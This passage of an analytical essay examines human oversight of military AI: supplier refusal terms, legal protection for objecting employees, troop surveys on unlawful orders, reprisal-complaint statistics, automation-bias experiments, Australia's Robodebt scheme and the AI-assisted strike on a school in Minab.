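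A customer can reduce the danger by running the model on its own servers, as the Pentagon largely could with Claude, and by keeping a second supplier's product ready. The contract could also let the supplier refuse new uses immediately but require several months' notice before it withdraws from agreed ones. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A notice period should not force a supplier to support a use that the contract already forbids, but the people running the system still need a warning and a safe way to stop.

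### Staff who object to a military contract

Employees sometimes get their company to refuse. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let its contract lapse. But in 2024 it fired about 50 workers over sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google said the workers had disrupted its offices.

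Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket. OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon.

American law gives little protection to employees who object to their employer's contracts. Most work at will, and whistleblower laws rarely help someone who complains that a lawful contract is wrong. Federal labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but generally not over their employer's choice of customers. California forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which may help an engineer who signs a petition, but probably not one who declines an assignment.

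An employee with a religious objection has a better claim. Federal discrimination law requires employers to accommodate religious beliefs, including some moral convictions held as strongly as a religion, unless doing so would substantially burden the business. A large AI company could often move a pacifist engineer to another team. An engineer's belief that the model isn't ready for combat is a technical opinion, which the law doesn't treat as religious.

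Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness who objected to arms work on religious grounds, worked at a foundry in Indiana until his employer moved him to a department that made tank turrets. Every other department also made weapons, so he quit. In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled that the state could not deny him unemployment benefits, but the ruling did not give him his job back.

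German law goes further, as it does for soldiers. In 1989 the Federal Labour Court heard the case of doctors at a drug company who refused to work on a treatment for nausea after learning that it might help soldiers keep fighting in a nuclear war. The court held that an employer must take a serious conflict of conscience into account when it assigns work. The employer could still dismiss the doctors if it had no other work for them, so an objector at a company with many customers is safer from dismissal than one at a company that sells only to the army.

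## What operators do in practice: surveys, complaint records, experiments and cases

The German doctors refused openly and went to court. Colleagues who shared their doubts but kept working did not bring cases, so case law can't show how often people use their rights. Surveys, complaint records and experiments cover more people, but few of those people run AI systems, and what they tell researchers may differ from what they do at work.

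### What troops say they would do

In June 2025 the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty US troops about unlawful orders. According to UMass Amherst (2025), 80 per cent understand that they have a duty to disobey some orders. *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025), the researchers' article in The Conversation, reports that 9 per cent would "obey any order", 9 per cent didn't know and 2 per cent had no comment.

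Many could also describe such orders. About a quarter wrote of orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional, which is close to the legal test, and 26 per cent gave harming civilians as an example without prompting.

Far fewer, between a third and a half depending on the order, said they would refuse a particular order to torture prisoners, to shoot civilians or let them starve, or to use a nuclear weapon against a city. These are among the clearest cases the duty covers, so many troops who know the rule don't expect to follow it.

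Their answers also depended on what they had just been thinking about. When the nuclear question came first, 69 per cent said they would drop the bomb, compared with 56 per cent of troops who had first answered questions about the duty to disobey. Reminding people that shooting civilians violates international law raised their willingness to refuse by 8 percentage points. A short reminder before a shift might therefore make operators more willing to refuse unlawful orders, though some respondents may only have wanted to sound consistent with the answer they had just given.

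The article doesn't explain how the lab recruited the troops or how well they represent the forces by rank and service. Some people also hide their views from researchers. In a survey of 1,470 US service academy students in 2019 and 2020, many supported following civilian orders that conflicted with democratic traditions when the questions let them conceal their individual answers.

Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, writes that whether troops would actually disobey is a "murkier question", in a column quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. An experiment with Dutch students suggests how much people's behaviour could differ from what they say they would do. In *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange asked 149 students to write a statement persuading others to join a plainly unethical study. About 77 per cent wrote it, 14 per cent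 refused, and 9 per cent reported the request to an ethics committee. When the researchers described the situation to 138 other students, only 4 per cent said they would obey, and 65 per cent said they would report it.

Soldiers have more training than students and much more to lose, so the same percentages won't apply to them. But most of the students who only imagined the request expected to report it, while fewer than one in ten of those who actually faced it did. Reporting is also the response for which operators have the most legal protection.

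Some of the troops in the Massachusetts survey imagined avoiding an order without openly refusing it, for instance by asking questions, creating a diversion or "becoming violently ill". Asking questions may well get the order changed, but feigning illness to avoid duty is a military crime and gives the commander no reason to think anything is wrong with the order.

The published results don't cover orders involving software. An order to keep a faulty classifier running is much less obviously wrong than an order to torture someone, so fewer troops would presumably refuse it.

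### Reprisal complaints and their results

The best recent figures on military reprisal come from the Defense Department's inspector general. Between April and September 2025, the office closed nine reprisal investigations, which can involve service members, civilian employees or contractor employees, and upheld the complaint in one. That case concerned a contractor, Honeywell, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The office also closed four investigations into whether a superior had restricted a service member's communications with Congress or an inspector general, and upheld the complaint in two. In one of these, a Navy captain had ordered a lieutenant commander in writing not to communicate with "other entities" on certain matters, with no exception for Congress or inspectors general.

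Thirteen cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the services and defence agencies conduct most investigations themselves. In the same months of 2024, the Department of Defense inspector general oversaw 138 of their investigations and released three reprisal and restriction investigations of its own.

Older figures cover many more complaints. Smithberger, of the watchdog group POGO, told Congress in *Testimony of POGO's Mandy Smithberger on Oversight of Department of Defense* that the Defense Department's inspector general had upheld only 7 of more than 1,300 complaints from civilians and contractor employees since 2011. She said the office had also dismissed 86 per cent of military cases without a full investigation.

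For civil servants, the Office of Special Counsel counts the "favorable actions" it obtains, such as settlements, rather than the share of complaints it upholds. *OSC's 2024 Accomplishments Include Record-Breaking Results and First-Ever Actions* (2025) reports 450 in the year to September 2024, the most in the office's history. The office receives thousands of complaints a year, including some about matters other than reprisal, so the figure is not a success rate for whistleblowers and can't be compared with the inspector general's figures.

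A low rate of upheld reprisal complaints can mean that few complainants suffered reprisal, or that many did but investigators could not prove it. Suppose investigators uphold ten of 100 complaints. The published rate would be 10 per cent whether only ten complainants suffered reprisal and investigators found them all, or 50 did and investigators could prove one case in five.

Some complaints are weak. Filing one takes little effort, and an employee who performs badly may sincerely believe that a dismissal was punishment for an unrelated report. Strong complaints can also fail, because managers seldom write down that they are punishing someone and colleagues may be afraid to give evidence. The case of the Veterans Affairs fellow who tested the claims tool would have counted as a failure when the Board dismissed his appeal, although a court later found his disclosures well supported.

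According to Smithberger's testimony, the Defense Department's inspector general dismissed military cases without full investigation at more than double the rate of the services' own inspectors general. This suggests that the dismissals depend partly on the investigators, since offices handling similar complaints should dismiss similar shares of them if weak complaints were the only cause. The department's office may have received weaker complaints, but a difference that large would need a good explanation. An outside reviewer could settle much of the question by reopening a random sample of closed files.

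Settlements also make the rate of upheld complaints harder to interpret, because an employer with a weak case has a reason to settle before investigators reach a finding, and a complaint settled that way is not counted as upheld. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *DoW OIG Impact Sheet* (2026) lists 54 reprisal settlements through mediation and similar methods. Federal News Network's *New tactics by DoD inspector general mean more whistleblower cases resolved* describes outcomes ranging from lump sums to removing negative marks from employment records.

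An upheld complaint may not lead to a remedy, because the inspector general can only recommend one, according to Federal News Network. The DoD Office of Inspector General's report on the summer of 2025 gives the status of four upheld cases. Three still awaited action, including one against a contractor that the office had reported on in 2024. In the fourth, from the Georgia Army National Guard, an Army general closed the case without taking action against the person who had restricted a soldier's communications.

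Decisions made outside their company can also harm contractor employees. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) investigated a complaint that a government employee had directed Goldbelt Integrated Logistics Services to remove a worker from a contract. The worker had made protected disclosures during a Navy investigation of that government employee.

These offices now have fewer resources or less independence than when they compiled some of the figures. POGO's *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks* reports that President Trump fired the Special Counsel in February 2025 and first replaced him with the secretary of veterans affairs, whose department generates more complaints to the Special Counsel's office than any other. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* finds that inspectors general are losing staff and doing less oversight. Their reports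 on the second half of the 2025 fiscal year took 106 days to reach the public, twice the recent average, though a government shutdown probably caused some of the delay.

A falling number of complaints would therefore be ambiguous too. Employers might be behaving better, or employees might have concluded that complaining is pointless.

### How often people override wrong advice from AI

Before operators can refuse or report anything, they have to disagree with the machine. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) showed several hundred people brief images and asked them to tell enemies from civilians and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

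AI errors can still mislead doctors who have been trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six cases with optional advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the others.

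Specialists doing familiar work were harder to mislead in a study by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice led them to abandon correct estimates about 7 per cent of the time. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

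The pathologists' 7 per cent isn't directly comparable with the result of the robot experiment, which counted only cases where the person and the machine disagreed. Still, it makes sense that people are more likely to stick to a judgement when they have good reason to trust it. An operator who has watched the same road for months is better placed than a newcomer to overrule the system when it flags the water tanker.

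Tests of accountability have produced mixed results, and the most direct ones are old. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had about 180 students fly a simulated aircraft with an unreliable automated aid. Students who expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer of the errors that come from trusting the aid. But *Automation Bias* (1998), a study of 25 professional pilots by Mosier and colleagues, found that telling pilots they would have to justify their performance made no difference, although those who already felt accountable did better. Perhaps professionals already expect to answer for their work, in which case a new warning about liability would add little.

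Extra work can make people worse at catching an AI's errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI. Some only had to flag errors, while others also had to correct them. Those who also had to correct errors engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. People sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts did.

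That result suggests that if operators have to write an explanation after halting a system, even a page of paperwork could lead a tired operator to decide that a flagged problem is probably fine. The explanation should be short, and someone other than the operator should do the repairs.

None of these experiments included a superior who ordered people to follow the machine. Older research on obedience suggests that such orders would matter a great deal. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, 65 per cent of participants gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks when the experimenter sat in the room. About a fifth did so when he gave his orders by telephone. When two other supposed participants refused to go on, only 10 per cent continued to the end. The Conversation cites research on real cases by the criminologist Eva Whitehead, which found that troops refuse more easily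 once others have done so. The checkpoint operators work alone in successive shifts, so none sees a colleague refuse.

No experiment seems to have compared operators by employment status. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) probably comes closest. It reports Dutch experiments on ordinary citizens and then on 1,345 civil servants. Neither group followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. Citizens were more inclined to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, but the civil servants weren't. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspected that a recent scandal over an algorithm used to check childcare benefits had made the civil servants more cautious. The experiments can't separate the effect of the scandal from the effect of being a civil servant.

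Volunteers in a laboratory also have no job to lose, so their choices are weak evidence of when an employee worried about losing theirs would halt a system. Researchers could test part of this cheaply by giving everyone the same faulty AI, promising some participants ten paid sessions, and telling the others that a client who dislikes delays will decide whether to invite them back.

### Robodebt

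Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was automated but involved no AI, shows what can happen when staff do notice the error. From 2015 to 2019 the government compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their annual income in tax records. If recipients didn't explain a discrepancy, the government often spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and demanded repayment.

Averaging annual income across fortnights fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits while earning nothing. Their annual income is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. This makes it look as if they hid A$500 of income in every fortnight on benefits and owe money. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people in this way.

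Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year didn't disclose the problem. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of the department, later admitted to the royal commission on the scheme that she had lacked the courage to speak up.

Early in 2017 Colleen Taylor, who checked debts for the agency that ran the scheme, wrote to the head of her department that the system was producing false debts and in effect stealing from the people it was supposed to serve. She also raised her concerns with senior managers. The scheme continued, and she left later that year.

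Terry Carney had more formal power. As a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, he ruled in five cases in 2017 that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government neither changed the scheme nor appealed, which would have brought the question before a higher court. Carney had served on tribunals of this kind for almost 40 years when his appointment expired that September, and the government didn't renew it. Nobody has proved that his rulings were the reason, and a government that lets a term expire seldom has to give one. The freelancer at the checkpoint would have the same difficulty proving why they weren't renewed.

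Deanna Amato, a welfare recipient, stopped the averaging by suing with the help of a legal aid service. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. The royal commission reported in 2023, and in 2024 Australia's public service commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times in connection with the scheme.

Taylor and the lawyers were civil servants, with more job security than most operators in the United States. Their objections failed because the people who received them could continue the scheme anyway. Reprisal statistics omit such cases, since an employee who is ignored but not punished has no reprisal to report. Stronger protection against dismissal might have encouraged more staff to object, but it wouldn't have obliged anyone to stop the scheme.

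### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing mostly children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American airstrike was a war crime. Other counts range from 150 to 175.

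Hudson (2026) notes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that the Maven Smart System, AI targeting software now supplied by Palantir, supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. That doesn't establish what Maven contributed to this strike, or what anyone using it noticed.

The main account of the causes comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays the findings that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed. The newsletter's headline names only AI, which was one of several causes the officials gave. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the school site as a target. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) also describes press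 reports of ignored warnings.

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be true even if Bloomberg's account is accurate, because software that correctly processes an old photograph of a military site will still recommend the wrong building.

David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said in June that a human always makes that decision, but that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). Claude was reportedly running within Maven at the time. Amodei's answer fits the evidence in Anthropic's court case that the company can't see how the military uses its model.

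The Pentagon could resolve much of this by releasing its findings, but it had not done so by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike. Until it does, the reports of ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI depend largely on the word of unnamed officials, some of whom may want to shift blame to a machine, a contractor or a rival office.

The missing details determine whether any operator could have prevented the deaths. If the only fault was an old image, the operator may have seen what looked like a lawful target and had no reason to refuse. If staff cuts left one analyst doing the work of five, the analyst may have had the right to question the target but no time. The most serious possibility is that someone gave a specific warning about the school, because that person knew enough to object but lacked the power to stop the strike. It would also matter whether that person was a soldier,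 a civil servant or a contractor's employee, and whom they told.

Hudson argues that the United States should require a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would have required taking Maven offline after Minab while investigators checked whether other targets relied on equally old images, but the United States has none.
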